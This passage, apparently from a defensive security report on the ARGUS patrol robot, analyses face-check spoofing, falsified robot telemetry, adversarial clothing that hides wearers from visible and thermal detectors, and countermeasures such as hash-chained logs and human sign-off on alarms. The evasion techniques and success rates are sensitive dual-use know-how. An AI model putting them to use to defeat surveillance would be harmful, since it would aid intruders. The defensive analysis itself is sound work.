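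Matching by person creates a subtler weakness. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password fools the face check and enters as employee 14. When the intruder logs in at that employee's desk, the system treats the login as normal because it has recorded employee 14 as being in the building. Fausto and colleagues argue that joint monitoring is more robust because an attacker has to defeat several systems. That is true only if the systems check the same fact separately, and here the login rule relies on the camera's identification.

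The same can happen after a software attack. Someone who controls the Raspberry Pi can falsely report an employee wherever one would explain a network alarm. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a study of attacks on factory robots, notes that attackers can replay or alter a robot's data to hide what it is really doing. One defence compares the data with physical signals, such as energy use, that don't travel over the production network. A separate meter at a patrol robot's charging dock could reveal that the robot reported a three-kilometre patrol but took only enough charge for one kilometre.

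### Attacks on several sensors at once

The thermally activated clothing described earlier evaded visible-light and infrared detectors together. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested clothing of this kind against ordinary and thermal cameras. Five volunteers wore it indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from every angle. Across five detectors, it hid the wearer in 71 percent of cases on average.

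People in ordinary clothes also went undetected in 9 to 20 percent of cases, partly because the team counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.6. The specially designed clothing still had a large effect. The two separate detectors, one for each type of camera, missed its wearer 61 and 64 percent of the time. If their misses were independent, both would miss the wearer about 39 percent of the time, but the clothing was designed to fool both at once.

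Zhu and colleagues tried eight defences, including adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign. This would catch clothing that hides the wearer from only one of the cameras, but not clothing that hides the wearer from both. The test did not include lidar or motion sensors.

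### What the proposed defences cover

The ARGUS team lists six defences that are in the prototype, under consideration or planned. The earlier tests of faces, patterns, software and network traffic indicate which weaknesses each would leave.

| Defence | What it covers | What it leaves open | Tested on a hybrid robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensing | Failure of one sensor, and attacks aimed at only one | Attacks on several sensors, and the shared broker | In ARGUS, but without any attempt to fool a sensor |
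| Paired detection engines | Bugs in only one engine | Shared rules, shared computer, missing traffic | In ARGUS, but without a comparison with one engine |
| Adversarial training | Patterns similar to those in training | New patterns, injected video | No; under consideration |
| Secure boot | Altered software at start-up | Attacks on running programs, stolen logins | No; planned |
| Encrypted channels | Eavesdropping, and tampering if messages are also authenticated | False images from the lens, compromised modules | No; planned |
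| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes to records | False entries at the time of recording | Signed reports only; protected event records planned |

Two recent papers show how redundancy could work during an attack. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a robot that loses an important camera to an attack, replaces it with one of five others and continues its task. In *RobResilience* (2026), an intrusion detector on a simulated robot passes its findings to a module that assesses whether the disruption is tolerable. *RobResilience* also cites a warning that fault tolerance is not enough when someone causes the failures deliberately. For example, having six identical cameras protects against a broken lens, but a printed pattern that fools one camera may fool them all.

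*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes early versions of similar defences from GuardAI, an EU project on cars and drones. One compares the output of an object detector with that of a model that labels every pixel in the same picture, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. Another switches to infrared when the ordinary picture is unreliable. The clothing that Zhu and colleagues tested is a reason not to rely on infrared alone.

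ARGUS proposes a blockchain for tamper-evident logs, but a simpler method gives most of the benefit. The software calculates a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 500, the codes from that entry onward stop matching. An attacker who controls the logging computer could recalculate all the codes, so the computer should send the latest one to another machine every minute, which limits undetected changes to the last minute of the log.

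If a site can do only some of this, it should start with the parts that the camera and network alarms share. In the earlier calculation, securing the broker led to fewer missed intruders than halving the camera's miss rate. Adversarial training can wait until a test with printed patterns shows a need for it.

### Rules for uncertain cases

No combination of these defences removes all doubt, so the operator needs rules for sensors that disagree or stop reporting. The most important extends the earlier rule for face matches to every sensor, so that a fooled or silent sensor never clears a person and only a human can close an alarm. On the least favourable reading of ARGUS's figures, allowing a face match to cancel other alarms would let one armed stranger in seven pass, however good the weapon detector was.

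Every sensor, not just the face matcher, should be able to report "cannot tell", because silence can mean an empty corridor, a covered lens or a crashed program. The control room should get an alarm if a sensor reports "cannot tell" or nothing at all for more than about a minute.

The robot should also report its confidence in each alarm, and staff should check that figure against how often past alarms were real. If 200 past alarms had a confidence of 90 percent and only 120 were real, the display should show 60 percent for such alarms. This correction works for ordinary errors but not for attacks, because an adversarial pattern can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

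A person should decide on any use of force and on any entry that the badge system has not already approved. The ARGUS design is less strict. Its barrier gates open automatically for authorised vehicles, and the system can react on its own in critical circumstances. *SMS-I*, a security tool for cyber-physical systems, divides the work more clearly. Its software turns events into alerts, and an operator decides which are real incidents.

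Human approval adds little if the operator trusts the robot too much. *Augmenting Surveillance System Capabilities by Exploiting Event Correlation and Distributed Attack Detection* points out that large sites have few operators for many sensors, some of which are unreliable. An operator who gets an alarm every four minutes may accept the robot's conclusion without checking it. The screen should therefore show the picture and the network record before the robot's conclusion.

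A site can measure how much its guards over-trust the robot by planting errors. Suppose a supervisor adds 20 false recommendations to admit someone over a month, and the guards reject 14. At that rate, if the robot wrongly recommends entry for 3 percent of strangers, the guards would admit about 0.9 percent. With only 20 cases, the true share of errors that guards catch could be from about 48 to 85 percent, so combining several months of results would give a better estimate. If the guards reject none, they are not catching the robot's errors.

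Staff also need to practise working without the robot. Once a month, a supervisor can switch it off without warning and measure how long the control room takes to notice and how long a guard takes to cover the route. A guard walking at 1.5 metres per second needs about 17 minutes to cover a 1.5-kilometre route, and so can't match a robot that passes each door every ten minutes. The supervisor therefore has to choose in advance which doors to leave to fixed cameras. The network monitor should keep running during the drill, which is another reason to install it beside the network switch.
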